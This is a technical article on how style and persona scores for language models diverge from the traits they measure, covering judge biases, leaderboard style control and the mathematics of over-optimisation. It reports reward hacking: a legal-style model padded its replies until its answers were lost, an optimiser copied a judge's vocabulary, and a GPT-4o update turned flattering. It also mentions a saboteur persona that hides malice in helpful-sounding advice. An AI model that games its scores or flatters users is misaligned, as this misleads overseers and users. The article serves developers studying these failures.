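# Goodhart's law in style and persona tuning: telling a real change in a language model from a gain on the metric

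## What a style or persona score is, and how a model is tuned toward it

Style tuning and persona tuning adjust an already trained language model to write in a manner, or act out a character, that its developers have chosen. A company might want its assistant to sound warmer, drier, less wordy or more curious. Developers cannot read enough replies to judge whether the tuning has worked, so they track a score for the quality they want. The score can come from a small classifier, a larger model with grading instructions, a questionnaire or users' votes. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it, applies to all of these.

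*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes how a group at the Oxford Internet Institute tried to make five language models, including GPT-4o, warmer. The group defined warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone without changing the facts, and trained the models on the rewrites. They tracked progress with SocioT Warmth, a metric built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 computes the probability of a reply after words like "My friend said" and again after words like "The stranger said", and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. For all five models, the score rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data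 and then flattened.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that number. People rated replies to the same question for empathy, and SocioT Warmth put 31% of the pairs in the same order, where chance would give about half. Empathy and warmth are not quite the same, which weakens this comparison a little. In a few hand-written probes, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a message of sympathy that ended with an offer to listen scored 0.091. Shi and colleagues suspect that length drives the score in texts this short. The Oxford models also wrote shorter replies after tuning (734 characters on average, down from 877), so length may explain part of the rise in their scores.

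Length does not explain all of the gain, though. Ibrahim and colleagues also showed outputs to human raters, who found the tuned models warmer than the originals. Shi and colleagues trained their own models on warm replies and scored them with six other evaluators, which matched the human orderings in 70% to 80% of pairs. The warm model beat both the untuned model and a mixed-tone one in 17 of 18 comparisons. The gain was real even though the score was a bad measure, but nobody could have learned that from the rising curve alone. Any report that a model has become warmer, wittier or more candid raises the same question of whether the manner of its replies has changed or only its score.

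### Terms

The *target style* is the manner of writing or the character that the developers want, as opposed to any measurement of it. The *training score* is the number they tune the model to raise, as a proxy for the target style. A *held-out score* also measures the target style, but is not used to train the model, filter the data or choose which saved version of the model (checkpoint) to keep. SocioT Warmth was not a held-out score in the Oxford work, because Ibrahim and colleagues used it to choose the checkpoint after two passes. Their human ratings can serve as a held-out score.

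A *judge* is any model that grades text, such as a small classifier, an embedding model (which turns texts into vectors and compares them) or a language model with a grading prompt. The *policy* is the language model being tuned, treated as a probability distribution over possible replies. The *reference model* is the same model before tuning, and *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's.

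### Style, persona and character training

Style is how a model words things, while a persona should also show in what the model chooses to do. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, including traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, as long as their values stay the same. A change of tone between settings is therefore no evidence that a model has lost its persona, and a constant tone is weak evidence that the model has kept it.

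A model's wording and its choices can vary separately. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained small open models to take on eleven personas. Asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined, each in its own voice. Another of the eleven personas is a saboteur that hides malice inside advice that sounds helpful, and a judge that grades only tone could give it full marks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) targets a disposition toward risk, which is even further removed from wording, since a model can describe itself as cautious in any tone while choosing recklessly. Researchers use the word "persona" loosely, however. Ibrahim and colleagues call their warmth tuning "persona training", although they aimed to change how the models communicate without changing their general identity as an AI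 assistant.

Developers call the deliberate version of this work character training. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes it as the part of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text) that shapes a model's personality, values or manner of response. Anthropic made it an explicit stage with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, has outlined the procedure. Researchers write down traits, and the model generates questions a user might ask that bear on each trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Character training uses the ordinary post-training algorithms, as Lambert points out in *An Introduction to Character Training*, but with a more precise target.

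Character training has no answer key. A maths problem has a correct answer and a program passes or fails its tests, but there is no list of the right replies for a curious assistant, and two replies can both be witty without sharing a word. Even with a careful description of the trait, a person or a judge model has to decide whether each reply fits it. Maiya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that academic research had established neither training methods nor evaluation criteria. Interconnects' *Character training*, an essay from the same year, called character "more of an art than a hill to climb", and Anthropic said its Claude 3 work relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. A held-out score matters so much here because developers who doubt a warmth score can't work out the right answer themselves, as they could with a maths problem, and can only measure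 warmth again in some other way.

### Four ways of tuning, and where the score enters

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example replies in the target style and adjusts its weights to make those replies more probable, one word-piece at a time. The Oxford researchers' earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the prompt they used to produce their examples. They told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and use an inclusive "we", while keeping every factual detail unchanged, adding little length and leaving out emojis.

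That training objective contains no warmth score, but a score can still affect the tuned model. Developers may grade the examples first and keep only the best, in which case the model learns whatever the grader rewarded, including the grader's mistakes. Lambert mentions cruder filters that remove phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data. Developers may also use a score to choose a checkpoint. Ibrahim and colleagues saved each of their open-weight models at eight points, from half a pass through the training data to ten passes, and compared them using SocioT Warmth. They chose the point where the score levelled off rather than the one where it was highest. Because they had only eight checkpoints to choose from and used that rule, a flawed score could do little harm.

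Preference optimisation works from pairs, each made up of one reply to prefer and one to avoid for the same prompt. The common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, lowers this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, y⁺ the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, σ the logistic function and β a constant that controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

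The score affects tuning through the choice of which reply is preferred. In the procedure Askell describes, a judge ranks the replies, so the judge's preferences determine every label. Maiya and colleagues avoid a judge at this step. For each persona, they write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements and give it to a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air. They treat its replies as preferred and the student model's own replies, written without the constitution, as rejected. But the two models' writing also differs in ways unrelated to the persona, and DPO can't distinguish those differences from the persona. They then apply supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 transcripts in which the model describes its own character or talks with a copy of itself.

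Reinforcement learning puts the score at the centre. The policy writes replies, a judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more probable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score r of the policy's replies y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets its size.

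Shi and colleagues did this on a small scale for empathy. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight completions for each prompt. A second model, GLM-4-9B-chat, gave each completion three marks from 1 to 5, for understanding the user's state of mind, expressing itself warmly and meeting the need behind the message. The reward was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so that a low mark on any one pulled down the result, plus a smaller term for general quality. It also included a deduction for length beyond 768 tokens, because the designers expected the policy to learn to raise its score by writing longer answers. Users can also supply the score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert notes that neither the company's offline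 evaluations nor its trials on live users had caught the problem.

Best-of-n selection changes which replies users see without changing the model's weights. The policy generates n replies to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the judge gives a small bonus for exclamation marks, they will be more common in the selected replies than in the policy's usual output, and the difference grows with n. Developers can also use selection to filter training data by fine-tuning the model on the winning replies, which trains the effect of the bonus into the weights. The mathematics of over-optimisation describes how quickly the score diverges from the style it is meant to measure as n, or the amount of training, increases.

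### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar wording of his law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Wang and colleagues, a language model's high scores go together with real quality early in training, but stronger optimisation then moves the policy toward kinds of reply that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

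*Reward hacking* is the severe case, in which the proxy (here, the training score) rises while the true objective falls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by two conditions. Before tuning, the proxy must correlate with the true objective on the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is the reference model. After tuning, the policy must do worse on the true objective than the base policy did, that is, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J is the average return and R the true reward. The first condition excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, and the second excludes results that are disappointing but no worse than the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition.

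Laidlaw and colleagues' plainest example is a traffic simulator. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but a policy that maximises it blocks the motorway on-ramps with self-driving cars, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, which fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when they trained on a weaker reward model with no penalty for drift. They found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too.

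The definition is strict for style work. Under it, a model whose wit score doubles while its replies stay as dull as before has not hacked anything, even though its developers have gained nothing. It helps to separate three outcomes instead.

In the best of them the target style has improved: held-out scores rise along with the training score, and nothing else gets worse.

Sometimes only the score improves, while held-out scores stay flat or fall. Reward hacking is the case where the model ends up below its starting point. Shi and colleagues' data include a mild example. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to vary its tone by subject, and its SocioT Warmth rose from 0.0100 to 0.0131, higher than the version trained to be warm throughout. But five of the six better evaluators scored it slightly below the untuned model. Nobody had tuned it to raise SocioT Warmth, so optimisation pressure did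 not cause the rise, but a team that watched only that number would have reported a gain in warmth.

In the remaining outcome, the targeted trait really improves but *off-target behaviour*, meaning anything the tuning was not supposed to change, gets worse. The empathy run by Shi and colleagues looks like an example. GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward, scored the tuned model's counselling replies at 3.92 out of 5, up from 3.59, while correct answers on a trivia test fell from 35% to 29% and the score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. That was one training run on one model. In the much broader Oxford result, warmth tuning raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points across five models and four tests of factual accuracy.

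The two groups disagree about what caused the losses. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations from the same public collection, without rewriting them to be warmer, and saw comparable losses, which suggests that the data was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues saw little or no loss when they trained on conversations rewritten in a cold style, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The cause matters for repairing such a model, but it doesn't change how the Oxford models are classified, since they were warmer than before and wrong more often.

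## Choosing a score and testing it before any training

Developers can find many of the faults in a style score before they train anything by testing it on text whose style they already know. Shi and colleagues exposed the weakness of SocioT Warmth this way. A team can run such checks on every score it is considering.

### Five kinds of score

A style classifier is a small model trained on two sets of text, one in the target style and one not. Given a single reply, it returns the probability that the reply belongs to the first set. It learns whatever separates the sets, which can be much cruder than the style. If the witty examples came from a forum and the dull ones from product manuals, the classifier may rely mostly on short paragraphs and missing headings.

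An authorship-similarity embedding is trained to place passages by the same person near each other. The score is the cosine similarity between the reply's vector and the vectors of samples of one writer's prose, and it is close to 1 when they point the same way. But people often write about the same subjects repeatedly, so the score can reflect subject matter instead of style. A reply about whaling may score as similar to Melville even if its sentences are nothing like his. Researchers have already tried this kind of similarity as a training reward.

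A judge model reads a written rubric, the prompt and one or two replies, then returns a mark or a choice. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post from the company behind a public chatbot leaderboard, prints a complete rubric for tone. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorts the chatbot's side of a conversation into five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". The instructions tell it to disregard the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject, but it may not do so. The post's example of a "very negative" reply flatly states that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The wording is curt, but any honest reply would have to reject the premise, so the grade may reflect the rejection more than the tone. Length and formatting are the other superficial features that matter here, and researchers have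 measured them best.

Personality questionnaires score a model's ratings of itself rather than its ordinary replies. The model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5, and a key converts the ratings into scores for traits such as extraversion. A trait score can rise because the model tends to agree with statements or choose flattering answers. It can also rise because the model has learned to describe itself as extraverted, and such self-descriptions don't always predict behaviour.

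Users give a thumbs-up to one reply or choose between two, and their ratings and votes are combined into an approval rate or a leaderboard rank. They are usually reporting which reply they liked, without being asked whether it was dry or curious. Long, neatly formatted, cheerful or flattering replies can all win votes without matching the target style.

### What judges prefer when the content is the same

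In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how far formatting alone sways a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. It gave each answer in two formats, plain prose and markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Five judge models then picked the better answer or declared a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so any preference for the first answer would cancel out. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an indifferent judge scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores +1.

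Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Soumik ran a similar test for length, in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. The table gives his results with a plain prompt that asked only for a verdict and a reason.

| Judge | Markdown over prose, all topics | Markdown over prose, creative writing | Padded answer over short one | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs that people also read |
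|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 53% |

The last column matters because markdown might simply be easier to read, in which case the judges would be right to prefer it. Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to chance. The sample is very small, and one of the readers had designed the experiment, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is still far outside the margin of error. Llama's 73% is further from the human figure than it looks, because the judges could declare ties and the readers never did. Llama chose prose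 in only 3% of the pairs, so when it didn't declare a tie, it almost always chose markdown. With ties left out, GPT-4o matches the readers at 57%.

These figures may not carry over to style work. Soumik's judges chose the better answer, whereas a style judge chooses the drier or warmer one, and formatting may affect the verdict less when the question is that specific. In creative writing, the topic closest to style work, the bias was much weaker, and for GPT-4o it was reversed, though each of those figures comes from only ten questions. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges. He has published the pairs, so a team can test its own judge on them.

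A team should run these bias tests with the exact prompt it will use in training, because the prompt changes the bias. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, but GPT-4o's preference for padded answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A team that improves its prompt after checking for one bias could introduce another without noticing.

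Judges also make mistakes unrelated to length or layout. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to contain a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Eight open reward models (judges that return one number for quality) scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs they were tested on. Results were much worse for particular flaws. When the rewrite had removed caveats that the answer needed, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. A judge like this would reward a model for dropping warnings, which is a risk when tuning for a direct or confident manner.

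The older paper *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Human judges can favor style over accuracy too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

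### Public votes, style control and Llama 4 Maverick

Public votes are the largest supply of human judgements, and the leaderboard now called Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has done the most to separate style from the rest of what voters like. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. In August 2024 its operators added terms for style:

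$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and each z compares the two replies on one feature: length, headers, bold type or lists. z is the difference between the two replies' values for that feature, divided by the sum of those values and then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes 20 tokens against 40 count for much more than 500 against 520. The regression estimates the strengths β and the style effects γ together. If a model wins mainly when its replies are longer, the length term accounts for much of its success, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

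LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports an effect of 0.249 for length and 0.019 to 0.031 for the three formatting features. Without length in the regression, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the replies that contained them. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

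The April 2025 post added tone and emoji to the same regression. Replies graded "very positive" beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With tone included, the number of emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). "Very negative" replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them, so even a strong general preference for cheerfulness can reverse when the user wants something else.

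That same month Meta showed how much a model could gain from being tuned for voters. It released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which its launch announcement attributed to an "experimental chat version". LMArena complained on 8 April that Meta had not made it clear enough that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes both statements. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that users noticed the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies.

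The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth with style control on, which corrects for length and formatting. LMArena then ranked the public release below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd, about thirty places below the experimental version. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap doesn't measure style alone. Still, it would be unwise to assume that correcting for token and heading counts removes every stylistic or other way a model can win votes by charm.

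Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model being tested is the one it will release. Providers may still test several variants privately, so they can choose the one voters like best. As a partial safeguard, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

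These corrections have to be kept up to date. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 a new way of collecting votes introduced two more biases, one toward the reply on the left and one toward models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each. In August 2025 it had found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, markdown and loading time, which can affect votes even though it is not part of the text.

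### Tests to run before training

The most basic test uses pairs of answers with the same content in different styles. For a score meant to capture dry humour, developers would take a hundred or more ordinary prompts and answer each one twice, once drily and once not, with the same facts and about the same length. People who don't know which version is which should confirm that the pairs differ in humour and little else. The score should then rank most pairs as those readers do, a test SocioT Warmth would have failed.

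Checking the pairs takes work. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs in which one reply met a particular user's wishes and the other ignored them. Five annotators rated every reply from 1 to 5. Replies that met the user's wishes averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on this measure and the others 1.4 to 1.5, which is the separation a test set needs. The replies were close in general quality, but the preferred ones scored 0.4 to 0.7 of a point higher on helpfulness. A score that used no information about the user could get some pairs right from that difference alone, as could a score that ignored style in a style test if the dry answers were also the better answers.

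Next, developers hold the style fixed and change the topic. The score should stay roughly level when the same dry voice discusses tax, football and grief. For an authorship embedding, a harder version of this test compares a passage by the target author on an unfamiliar subject with a passage by a different author on the target author's favourite subject. If the second passage scores higher, the embedding is mostly measuring topic.

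Ma and colleagues ran roughly the reverse of this check, because their benchmark is about content. They had a model reword every reply without changing its meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models moved by no more than 2.1 percentage points. A style score, by contrast, should fall if rewording removes the humour but keeps the facts.

The third test adds or removes one surface feature at a time, such as a heading, a bulleted list, an exclamation mark, an emoji or a paragraph that adds no information. It is best to make these edits by hand or with a simple script, because asking a language model to make a reply "more concise" may change other qualities too. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that prompting for one style feature can change others.

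The size of each shift means little until developers compare it with the effect of the style itself. Suppose the target style is humor, the untuned model's replies average 50 on the score, and good examples of the style average 70. If adding a bulleted list raises a reply's score by 8 points, the list alone covers two fifths of the 20-point gap, and a policy under training can learn to add lists far more easily than it can learn to be funny. The most direct form of the test compares a plain reply in the target style with a decorated reply that lacks it.

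Finally, developers should check how well length and formatting alone predict the score. They fit a simple regression that uses only counts of words, sentences, headings, bullets and punctuation marks, and test it on held-out replies. They then fit the same regression to people's ratings of the style. If the counts predict the score much better than they predict the human ratings, the score depends more on surface features than readers' judgments do.

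Ma and colleagues tested a version of this baseline. One classifier saw only the frequencies of 150 common function words such as "the" and "of", and another saw only five counts, including length and punctuation. Neither picked the preferred reply more than 65% of the time, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since five of the six small reward models they tested averaged only 66% to 71% across the same three subject areas. The comparison does favor the simple classifiers somewhat, because they were trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models were not. The rewording test is better evidence that the reward models were responding to content. Still, anyone who reports that a judge is 68% accurate should also report the accuracy of a classifier that only counts words.

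Developers should stop and change the score before training if decorated replies without the style regularly beat plain replies that have it. Otherwise, adding decoration could raise the score more easily than learning the style would. They should also stop if a change of topic moves the score as much as a change of style does, or if the count-only baseline matches human judgements as often as the score does. A small bias that shows up only in the one-feature test is less serious, and developers can go ahead if they track that feature during training. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement and depend on how hard the developers plan to tune, but they should write them down before seeing the results.

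### When length and formatting belong in the score

A good score may still correlate with length and formatting, because both sometimes help readers. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, and all five judges rightly preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of the pairs. The preference for markdown was also stronger on mathematics and factual questions than on creative writing, which Soumik suggests may partly reflect a real gain in readability for technical material. He does not report results by topic for his 30-pair comparison with human readers, so we can't tell from it how much of that preference people would share.

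Style control on leaderboards has the same difficulty. LMSYS points out that a model that explains its reasoning step by step will tend to write answers that are both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and quality on the vote. If it attributes part of the effect of good explanations to length, the corrected ranking will place models that explain well too low.

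The problem is worse when the feature is part of the target style. A terse persona writes short replies, and a warm one may well use more words to reassure. Removing every correlation with length from a terseness score would leave very little, and penalising a known bias during training can cause other problems. The sensible aim is a score that responds to length and formatting about as much as readers do when they judge the same style. Developers therefore learn more from the one-feature edits and the human ratings than from a correlation. A correlation between length and wit in ordinary replies might be harmless, but a score that rises when someone pastes in an empty paragraph is wrong.

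A score can pass every test and still be a poor training target. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to tune the same small language model, and also to pick the best of 16 replies from it. They compared each reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs with the quality of the resulting replies. The rank correlation was 0.37 for training and 0.26 for selection, which with only six models is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The least accurate reward model, at about 54%, gave the second-best results in both training and selection. Fixed pairs contain only replies that somebody thought to write, but training moves the language model toward any replies that score highly, including kinds the pairs don't cover.

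## Deciding how hard to tune: why score and style separate under pressure

Tests on fixed replies show how well a score works before anyone tunes toward it. The next decision is how hard to tune, and it depends on what happens to the score's errors once the model starts to change. For any reply, the training score S is the target style T plus an error E:

$$S = T + E$$

T is how much of the style the reply really has, on the same scale as the score S. E is everything else that affects the score, including length, favoured phrases, topic and randomness in the judge. The average of S can rise while the average of T falls, if the average of E rises by more.

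### Four ways to raise the error

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure's error is noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky ones. Suppose a judge scores replies for dry humour, and its scores vary by about a point between runs. The top-scoring replies will be drier than average, but most will also have been lucky and will score lower on a second run. This happens with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount for it.

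In *extremal* Goodhart, the score matches the style within the range of replies that people checked, but not beyond it. Short replies are a fair sign of a terse style, but a model that keeps shortening its replies will eventually leave out the answer. The mismatch can arise because the developers fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range, or because the conditions themselves change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. That change can be sudden, which makes it hard to anticipate.

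*Causal* Goodhart arises when a third factor produces both the score and the style, so raising the score directly does not change the style. Witty writers may use more parentheses because they have more asides to make, and tuning can add the parentheses without the asides. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case of automatic prompt tuning in which the optimiser raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

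*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. A team that pays contractors for every example a warmth classifier accepts will soon receive examples written for the classifier. Meta also fits the pattern, because it tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena's voters and so made Arena's measure less reliable. The policy being tuned could in principle be the second party. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to act this way and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

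### The noise discount

Noise alone has a predictable cost. Measure S and T in standard deviations from their averages among untuned replies, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal (a bell curve in two dimensions), then

$$T = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$$

where U averages zero and is independent of S. Among replies that score k standard deviations above average, the U term averages out and the mean of T is rk. Selecting for k standard deviations of score therefore yields only r times k of the style.

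With r = 0.6, for example, the best of 16 replies scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average but has only about 1.1 standard deviations more of the style. In raw points, the style gain is an even smaller fraction of the score gain. When the error is independent of the target, Gao and colleagues' formula gives r² points of style for each point of score. At r = 0.6, a 10-point rise in the score contains 3.6 points of style and 6.4 points of error.

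Developers can estimate r by asking people to rate a few hundred untuned replies, several per prompt, and computing the correlation within prompts. A correlation across prompts can mislead because some questions invite warm replies from any model, whereas tuning mostly affects which of the possible replies to a given question the model produces.

Under these assumptions, harder tuning always produces more of the style, as long as r is positive. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but the model never gets worse. Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall as they optimised harder, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

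### When tuning does worse than the discount

The discount assumes that extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is merely useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, and that long tails make the strong form more likely.

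*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a penalty on KL divergence does not solve the problem when errors in the score have heavy tails. A policy can leave nearly all of its replies unchanged and very occasionally produce one with an enormous score. If it produces replies scoring above t with probability c/t, the average score rises by about c, however large t is. As t grows, these replies get rarer and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The average score can therefore rise by any amount while the average quality stays the same.

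This looks unlikely for most style scores. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, and a bounded score, such as a judge's mark from 1 to 5, rules the problem out. SocioT Warmth is the logarithm of a ratio, so it has no upper limit. Even light tails guarantee good results only if the error is independent of the quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

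The other weak assumption is that r stays the same. Developers measure it on replies from the untuned model, but tuning changes the replies. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) made this happen in *Better Call Reward* with a crude score for sounding like a lawyer, which counted case citations, legal terms and words. They used reinforcement learning to tune Qwen3-8B toward that score on yes-or-no legal questions. The average reply grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations became about ten times as common. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

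The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. Before tuning, 90% of its replies ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and afterwards 11% did. The set-up cut every reply off at 256 tokens (word-pieces), but the score still rewarded length beyond that point, so replies filled the space and the last line was often lost. Sahoo and Shenk can't say how much of the fall came from the cut-off and how much from a learned habit of not committing, and they made only one training run. Either way, it is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because extra words did little harm in replies of ordinary length but a great deal once they pushed the answer past the limit.

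### What a KL penalty does to a small bonus

The standard reinforcement-learning objective, average score minus β times KL divergence, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here r(y) is the score of reply y, no longer a correlation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

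$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes π* as an exponential tilt of the reference distribution. The tilt multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score, and a small β makes that factor large.

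Suppose that 2% of the untuned model's replies contain a *tic*, such as opening with "Ah, the eternal question". The judge gives those replies a bonus of 0.5, though the tic is unrelated to their quality. The tilt multiplies the odds of the tic by e^(0.5/β). The tic then appears in about 5% of replies at β = 0.5, 20% at β = 0.2, and 75% at β = 0.1.

The tic adds 0.5 times its frequency to the average score. At β = 0.1, its spread from 0.02 to 0.75 of replies has raised the average by 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.02), or about 0.37 points, without improving the rest of the reply. Because the tic was unrelated to quality in the untuned model, the tilt acts on the two separately, and replies with the tic are still exactly as good on average as replies without it.

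The same tilt also makes the style the developers wanted more common, so the choice of β matters. In an extended version of the invented example, 10% of untuned replies are truly dry, independently of the tic, and the judge gives each of these one point. The table shows the optimum at each setting, with KL in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| β | Dry replies | Replies with the tic | Score gain from dryness | Score gain from the tic | KL from dryness | KL from the tic |
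|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.30 | 2.39 |

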